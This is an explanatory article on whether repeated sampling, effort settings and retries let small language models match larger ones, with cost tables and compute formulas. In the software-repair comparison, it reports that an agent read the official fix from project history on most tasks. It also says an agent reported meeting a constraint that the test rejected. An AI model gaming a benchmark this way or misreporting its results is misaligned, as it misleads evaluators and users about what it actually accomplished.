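Majority voting was the most reliable way to use a large budget. Choosing the longest answers never beat it at the same number of tokens, and widening the beam did not improve beam search and often made it worse. For a small budget, Agarwal and colleagues recommend that some models, including R1 and QwQ-32B, make many attempts and use the first answer to finish. For others, such as Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, they recommend a single ordinary answer.

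Stopping early probably saves fewer tokens than reported. For QwQ-32B, the reported totals are 10,400 tokens for first-to-finish and 106,000 for a full vote. But the chosen answer alone averaged about 9,600 tokens, and the seven other attempts were each about as long by the time it finished. Counting them brings the first-to-finish total to about 77,000 tokens, a saving of 28% instead of 90%.

The study does not match models on compute, but its results allow a rough comparison. The table uses majority votes over eight answers and counts only the parameters active for each token.

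| Model | Active parameters | Tokens per question | Trillion FLOPs per question | AIME problems solved, of 60 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 89,600 | 5,700 | 51 | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 106,000 | 6,800 | 49 | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | about 5B | 32,000 | 330 | 49 | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22B | 35,800 | 1,600 | 39 | 70.7% |

Qwen3-32B beat the 235B model on AIME but used 3.6 times as much arithmetic, so the result does not show that a small model wins at equal compute. The 235B model was not trained to reason at length, and its solutions averaged about 4,500 tokens, so the limit of 5,000 tokens per answer probably cut off many of them. GPT-OSS-120B, a mixture of experts, matched the two 32B models with about a twentieth of their arithmetic. Most of that advantage comes from its small number of active parameters, and the rest from its shorter answers.

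R1 and QwQ-32B both solved 49 AIME problems with a vote over eight answers, but R1 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, 7.5 points higher than QwQ-32B. Extra samples from QwQ-32B did not close the gap on questions that depend on scientific knowledge.

### Plotting score against compute

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they think. Running a model at each setting gives a curve of score against compute, and plotting two models' curves on the same axes shows which one scores higher at any budget in the range.

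Thinking Machines Lab published such curves for Inkling-Small and Inkling, the mixtures of experts with 12B and 41B active parameters. It ran each model at five settings, from minimal to extra high, on command-line tasks, instruction following, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On that exam, the smaller model scores higher at every budget tested, and its best score is 31.6% against the larger model's 29.7%. The smaller model is therefore the better choice for this exam even when compute is not a constraint.

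The result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, because Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling-Small later, with better data and methods, and partly with guidance from the larger model. The larger model still has broader knowledge and is more factually accurate.

Inkling also leads on at least one agent benchmark. On τ³-Banking, a set of simulated banking tasks, Inkling completed 23.7% of tasks using 8,400 tokens per task, and Inkling-Small completed 15.5% using 5,100. By the lab's formula, an attempt takes about 690 trillion FLOPs for Inkling and 120 trillion for Inkling-Small, so the smaller model could make five attempts with the compute of one Inkling attempt. To match Inkling's score, the extra attempts would need to solve only about one in ten of the tasks Inkling-Small fails on a single attempt, if a checker could identify the successes.

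### What an agent's attempt costs

An agent calls a model many times on one task, running commands or editing files between calls. Each call processes the record of the work so far, so the total compute depends on the number of calls as well as the amount of text the model generates.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how effort settings affect cost in eight current models. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna, terra and sol, listed from cheapest to most expensive. On software-repair tasks that sol solved at every setting, raising the effort from low to extra high nearly doubled the number of calls, from 14.7 to 28.4, and raised the average cost from $0.27 to $1.24. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. In one set of easy tasks, luna needed 5.4 calls with low effort and 21.5 without reasoning, which made it 4.6 times as expensive without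 reasoning.

Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), they cost 1.27 times as much and took 4.1 times as long. GPT-5-nano, the model with the lowest price per token, made the most calls and averaged 144 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Gemini 3 Flash.

If a model succeeds with probability p and keeps trying until it does, the expected cost of a solution is

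cost of a successful attempt + (1 − p)/p × cost of a failed attempt

When failed attempts use 1.27 times as much compute as successful ones, a model that succeeds 60% of the time needs 11% more compute per solution than it would if every attempt used as much as a successful one. For a model that succeeds 10% of the time, the increase is 24%. Estimating compute from successful attempts alone therefore underestimates the weaker model's compute per solution by more.

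Costs grow quickly on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an average attempt took 262.5 model calls, 94 minutes and $48.40. The cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra was the strongest model, and a low cost per solved task doesn't help with tasks the cheaper model never solves.

### Why the next attempt often fails too

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) used recorded runs to calculate what happens when an agent restarts a failed task from scratch. The runs came from OpenHands with GPT-5, with four for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The third column is derived from Huang's solve rates.

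| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Share of remaining tasks the last attempt solved | Average spending per task | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 60% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 16% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 7% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 5% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

If all tasks had been equally hard and all attempts independent, four attempts would have solved 97% of the tasks. The actual figure is lower mainly because the easy tasks are solved first and the retries go to the hard ones, which is also why coverage curves flatten. Huang proves that when every attempt costs the same, differences in difficulty alone raise the average cost per solution with each retry, even if attempts at the same task are independent.

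An agent may also misread a requirement the same way on every attempt, in which case its own checks will not reveal the mistake. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which sol reported that its output met a numerical constraint, but the benchmark's test rejected it. Different models may fail in the same places too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of up to 20 coding requests. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions of their first failures were independent. Passing a failed task to another model may therefore help less than the two models' separate success rates suggest.

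Two other agents show a similar limit. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports that five fresh attempts raised one agent's solve rate from 33.2% to 49.5%, compared with the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent, and another's from 26.8% to 44.1%. In all three cases, three or four retries solved about a quarter of the tasks that failed the first time. The share was higher in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), where a single plain retry fixed 29.8% of 181 failed repairs to Python projects, about half the success rate of first attempts.

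### Small and large agents at the same price

The comparisons of current agents below use price. The last column is a rough estimate because it assumes that retries fix a quarter of the cheaper model's failures.

| Tasks | Cheaper model, one attempt | More expensive model, one attempt | Cheaper attempts for the price of one | Cheaper model with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 266 software repairs | Kimi K2.5: 56.0%, $0.11 | Claude Opus 4.6: 59.4%, $0.76 | 7 | about 67% |
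| Questions about code, and test writing | Gemini 3 Flash: 15%, $0.35 | GPT-5.4: 40%, $1.90 | 5 | about 36% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.6 luna: 70.8% | GPT-5.6 sol: 85.4% | up to about 9 | about 78% |

The software repair results come from *Scrouting* (2026) and favour the cheaper model, Kimi. To beat one attempt from Opus, Kimi would need to solve only 10 of its 117 failed tasks on retries. *Scrouting* also tested a cheaper aid than retrying, in which a 7B model first searches the code and passes what it finds to Kimi. With this help, Kimi solved 159 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while Opus alone solved 158 at $1.27.

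The second row comes from *SWE Atlas* (2026). If Gemini's attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard for it, five attempts would solve 56% of them, easily beating GPT-5.4. With realistic retries, Gemini, the cheaper model, probably falls slightly short.

For Terminal-Bench, Sun and colleagues report only each model's total spending across all five effort settings, $19 for luna and $165 for sol. The 70.8% is luna's score at its most expensive setting, so the true number of attempts is probably below nine, and luna seems unlikely to catch up. On 44 software-repair tasks, however, luna solved 25 and sol solved 26 at extra-high effort, after the researchers removed the project history in which agents could find the official fix. Before that, sol had read the fix on 75% of tasks at that effort. With so few tasks, the comparison can't establish that the two models are equally good,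 but luna's total spending on software repair was about a seventieth of sol's.

Extra compute also does not help when a task is too hard for the model. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of using more compute on 30 command-line tasks with three of their inexpensive models, and none did better than a single direct run.

In these comparisons, the more expensive model gets one attempt, though it could retry too. If a second attempt succeeds on 16% of failed tasks, as in Huang's data, Opus would score about 66% on the software repairs for roughly 1.4 times the price of one attempt. Kimi would still reach a similar score there for much less.

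A person can also retry a task with more effort instead of a larger model. Sun and colleagues simulated a rule that starts at the lowest effort and repeats a task at the highest only after a test has failed. On Terminal-Bench, the rule raised sol's success rate from 83.0% with the highest effort alone to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt at hard tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rule raised the cost by 88%.

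All these strategies depend on detecting that an attempt has failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling a result "oracle-assisted" if the benchmark's own verdict triggered the retries, because a real user would have to pay for another way to detect failure.

When a user cannot tell which runs succeeded, the useful measure is the share of tasks a model completes in every run. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran each task three times. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 70.8% of tasks in all three runs, at $0.63 per run, while Gemini 3 Flash completed 48.4% at $0.05. Counting all three runs, Flash costs far less per reliably solved task ($0.31 against $2.67), but running it more times would not make up for its lower reliability, because the user would not know which results to keep. The choice of measure can also change rankings. Among 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026),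 which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth by cost per successful attempt and second by cost per task that succeeded all 20 times.

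## When training compute counts too

The comparisons so far leave out training compute, and training a large model takes far more arithmetic than training a small one. A developer who never trains the large model can use the difference to draw extra samples from the small one. Training happens once, while every answer adds to the total compute, so the value of that saving depends on how many questions the model will answer. Liu and colleagues list training FLOPs beside inference FLOPs, but for only 500 questions, and at that scale training is nearly the whole total.

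### Adding training to the total

For each token of training text, a model first does the same forward calculation as when it answers, at about two FLOPs per parameter. It then does a backward calculation, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much. Training therefore takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this to the cost of serving the model. With repeated sampling included, the lifetime total is:

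total FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens per answer × samples × questions

Meta trained the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, according to Sardana and colleagues. With that much data, training an 8B model takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and training a 70B model takes 6.3 × 10²⁴. Training only the 8B model saves about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A 1,000-token answer from the 70B model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so the saving is enough compute for about 40 billion such answers. A service that answers a billion questions a day would use that much in 40 days.

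The saving can also go to extra samples from the 8B model. Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes, and let R be the number of tokens the large model would generate over its lifetime, divided by the number of training tokens. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the small model's samples per question gives:

samples = M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

The first term is the familiar ratio at equal inference compute, and the second is the training saving, spread over all the questions. For the 8B and 70B models, with one 1,000-token answer per question from the large one:

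| Questions over the model's lifetime | R | 8B samples per question at equal total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.07 | about 360 |
| 10 billion | 0.67 | 44 |
| 100 billion | 6.7 | 12 |
| 1 trillion | 67 | 9 |

Counting training compute can reverse which model does better. On introductory APPS problems, Code Llama 7B needs about 15 samples to match one from the 70B model, but equal inference compute allows only ten. If both models had been trained on the same number of tokens, counting training would allow 15 or more samples as long as R stayed below about 5.4.

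Without a checker, though, no saving in training compute would let Llama-3-8B match a single answer from the 70B model on MATH, because the 8B model's accuracy levels off below that.

Counting training compute also makes sense only for someone deciding what to train. For someone choosing between two models that anyone can download, inference compute is the right measure, because that person does not have to train either one. A developer also cannot claim the full saving in training compute if the small model learned from the large one's outputs, as several of the strongest small models in earlier sections did, because the large model had to be trained first.

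### Search in place of training on a board game

Researchers measured this exchange on games before they measured it on language models. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself and searches ahead through possible moves. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, then varied how many positions each network could examine before moving, from one to 512.

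On a 9×9 board, a network with ten times the training compute could match another's strength using about a fifteenth of the search. This trade-off held until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training for the same gain in strength, and later explained that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. The advantage of search therefore shrinks as the number of positions grows, which is the role R plays in the formula above.

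### A small PaLM 2 model against one 14 times larger

The best-known test of trading training compute for inference compute in language models is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, using the 500 test questions in MATH-500. Both models were trained on the same amount of text. The larger model gave one greedy answer per question, with no search, voting or reward model.

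The small model had two ways to use extra compute:

- In the revision method, the researchers trained it further on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time it saw its most recent attempts and wrote another. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a reward model or a vote picked the final answer from the whole sequence.
- In the search method, a reward model scored each step of a solution. The system used either beam search or weighted voting over independent samples.

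Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved them in 2,048 samples, then chose the best settings for each level. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, for example, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked better on harder ones. Choosing settings by difficulty achieved similar accuracy to weighted voting over independent samples with as little as a quarter of the compute.

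#### How much compute each side received

Snell and colleagues count four FLOPs per parameter for each generated token instead of two, because the reward model is the same size as the small model and reads all of the small model's output. This halves the training term in the formula, to 1.5 × (M − 1) / R. With M = 14, the formula gives the small model 258, 63 and 16 scored answers per question at the three values of R they tested.

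Their formula also applies the doubled rate to the larger model, although that model doesn't use a reward model. Using two FLOPs per parameter for the larger model reduces the allowances, most of all at the highest load. The second column below shows how many answers each R corresponds to for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| R | 1,000-token answers served | Small model's scored answers, as published | With the larger model charged only for its own answer |
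|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.2 billion | 258 | 251 |
| 0.40 | 6 billion | 63 | 56 |
| 11 | 165 billion | 16 | 9 |

The earlier preprint, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), gives R as 0.16, 0.79 and 22. It counted two FLOPs per parameter. The differences in R and in FLOPs per parameter cancel, so both versions compare the models at the same allowances. Anyone quoting the result needs to say which version the ratio comes from.

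#### What they found

The table shows how the small model's accuracy compared with the larger model's, in relative terms:

| Method and questions | R = 0.08 | R = 0.40 | R = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions, easy | ahead by 21.6% | ahead | ahead |
| Revisions, medium | ahead | ahead by 3.5% | behind |
| Revisions, hard | ahead | behind | behind by 37.2% |
| Search, easy | ahead by 19.1% | roughly level | roughly level |
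| Search, medium | roughly level | behind by 35.6% | behind by over 30% |
| Search, hard | roughly level | behind by over 30% | behind by 52.9% |

Extra compute at test time worked better than a larger model when the questions were easy or when the model would answer few of them. For hard questions, a larger model was better unless there were few to answer. On the hardest fifth of the questions, no search method made meaningful progress at any budget, which fits the ceiling on coverage seen in other experiments. The corrected allowance at R = 11 would make the comparison there somewhat less favorable to the small model.

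Two features of the design favour the small model. First, the small model had further training and a reward model built for these problems, while the larger model had neither. Second, at a light load, the larger model could have drawn more samples with little extra compute. At R = 0.08, training accounts for 97% of the larger model's total compute, so letting it vote over eight answers would have raised that total by only about 18%. Snell and colleagues did not test this.

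Another problem is that the comparison used the answer key to sort questions by difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tried estimating difficulty from the reward model's scores, which worked nearly as well in their other tests. But this took 2,048 scored samples per question, about eight times the small model's largest allowance, and they left that compute out of the totals. Practical use would require a way to estimate difficulty with less compute.

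To check whether the conclusion depended on a good reward model, they reversed 20% of its judgements at random. The small model could still beat the larger one on easy and medium questions at light loads. A plain vote over ordinary samples generally lost to the larger model.

### Stopping training early

The same arithmetic applies to one model at two stages of training. In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026) gave extra attempts to versions of open models saved partway through training. On HumanEval, an early version of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, matched the finished model's single attempt when given eight attempts per problem. The early version had used 92% less training compute. The finished model did better still with eight attempts. The benchmark's tests determined which attempts were correct.

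The saving in training compute lasts until the extra attempts use it up. Amer and colleagues give a formula for that point. In their example, a training run of 3 trillion tokens stops at 40%, and the resulting model needs eight times the compute per answer. They calculate that stopping early saves compute overall for the first 1.5 billion answers of 1,024 tokens. Their formula assumes that training on a token takes six times as much compute as generating one. The usual counts are six FLOPs per parameter for training and two for generating, a ratio of three, which halves the limit to about 750 million answers.

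### Why repeated sampling changes the best way to train

Developers can also choose a model's size and training length with repeated sampling in mind. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, which a DeepMind team derived in 2022. The rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for the compute needed to run it.

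Sardana and colleagues showed that counting inference compute as well as training compute favours smaller models trained for longer. If a model is expected to generate 2 trillion tokens, they estimate that a 7B model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends could match a 13B model with 17% less total compute. They estimate that this starts to matter at about a billion requests, assuming one answer per request.

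Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the idea to many answers. Their Train-to-Test scaling laws choose three things together: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the number of samples per question k. There are two limits, one on training compute (6 × N × D) and one on inference compute per token of the answer (2 × N × k). One version of the law predicts the model's loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives the right answer more probability:

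loss ≈ E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + G / kᶜ

E, A, B, G and the three exponents are constants that the researchers fit to trained models. The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, and the last is the gain from repeated sampling.

If a developer halves N, the same training compute covers twice as many tokens, and the same inference compute generates twice as many samples. The second term of the formula gets worse because the model has fewer parameters, and the third improves because the model trains on more tokens. At the size Chinchilla recommends, small changes in these two terms cancel out. The extra samples also improve the fourth term, so the best model is smaller than Chinchilla recommends. At the best size, the harm from shrinking the model slightly further equals the combined gains from more training tokens and more samples.

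A second version of the law predicts coverage directly, using the same beta distribution of problem difficulty as the forecasts by Kazdan and colleagues. Both versions put the optimum far above 20 training tokens per parameter, and the second puts it higher.

The number of questions does not appear in these laws. Each system uses the same compute for training and for each token of the answer, so their totals match however many questions they answer. Unlike in the setup Snell and colleagues tested, the small model has no training savings to spend on samples, so its advantage has to come from how it uses an equal budget.

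### Testing the recommendation

Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, 85 from an earlier scaling study and 21 that they trained well beyond the usual range. To check the forecasts, they fitted the laws to the older models alone and predicted the results of the new ones. The loss version was off by 2.8% on average and the coverage version by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

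They measured coverage on eight tasks. Four are existing tests. LAMBADA involves predicting the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA contain science questions. For the other four, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,000 short completions each on simple facts, arithmetic, everyday cause and effect, and the location of objects.

The next table compares the best heavily trained small model with the model labeled Chinchilla-optimal in the paper. Both had a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 billion FLOPs per token. The inference budget determines the sample counts, which can be fractions because the researchers drew no samples and calculated coverage from the probability each model gave the correct answer.

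| Task | Small model | Samples | Coverage | Larger model | Samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M | 27 | 49.9% | 455M | 2.2 | 27.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 37M | 27 | 1.4% | 901M | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| SciQ | 37M | 27 | 1.2% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy | 149M | 7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |
| Simple facts | 84M | 12 | 14.6% | 901M | 1.1 | 5.8% |
| Arithmetic | 37M | 27 | 57.9% | 901M | 1.1 | 18.4% |
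| Cause and effect | 37M | 27 | 8.1% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| Locations | 37M | 27 | 6.0% | 901M | 1.1 | 1.1% |

The small model won on all eight tasks. With this budget, the 37M model trains on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The 901M model trains on 4.7 billion, or about five per parameter, well short of the Chinchilla rule of about 20. Under that rule, the same budget would train a model of about 460M parameters. The 901M model was presumably the best at giving a single answer, so the small model was compared with a strong one-shot model, though not always one that follows the Chinchilla rule.

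The science scores are very low, probably because a model had to produce the exact wording of the answer without seeing any options. More importantly, most of these tasks have no checker, and 27 guesses at the last word of a passage help only if something can identify the correct one. These tasks therefore test the statistical argument but do not show that a small, heavily trained model would answer such questions better in practice. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, a data company, Roberts said the team chose simple tasks with one correct answer because success rates are hard to estimate when a problem has many valid solutions (*Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws*, 2026).

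The forecasts for large models are also uncertain because they extend the laws to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest in the experiments. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that they kept improving. They also found that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate how much extra text helps, which is a reason to expect the best amount of training to be less extreme than forecast.

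Some developers already train this way. Liquid AI trained LFM2.5-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. By the six-FLOP rule, that took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOPs, enough to train a 22B model according to the Chinchilla rule. Generating a token with the 350M model takes about a sixtieth of the arithmetic it would take with the 22B model.

### Whether the advantage survives further training

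Before releasing a model, developers almost always train it further on example answers or with reinforcement learning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long initial training can make a model respond less well to this further training. They expect the problem to grow as developers give smaller models more initial training, which the Train-to-Test laws recommend.

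Roberts and colleagues tested this by training all their models on example answers from the three science tasks. The small models still did better. On SciQ, a 149M-parameter model reached 56.1%, compared with 29.0% for the larger one. The gap narrowed when the training covered only the answers, not the questions, with an 84M model reaching 66.8% and a 347M model 57.6%. The recommended number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat but stayed far above what the Chinchilla rule gives.

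They did not test reinforcement learning, which most reasoning models go through and which takes additional compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied that stage on chess, where it was practical to train many models. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles that have one best move at each turn. They ran a full comparison of how to split the compute on four of the sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

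Reinforcement learning raised one-shot accuracy at every size, and the best share of compute to spend on it grew with the total, from 5% to 32% for the 20M model. It also raised coverage with 16 samples for the smallest model, but for the larger ones coverage stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Extra initial training often raised coverage more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model choose moves it already preferred, which improves a single attempt but adds little to 16. A developer who plans to draw many samples and check them should therefore put more of the budget into initial training than one who plans to draw a single answer.
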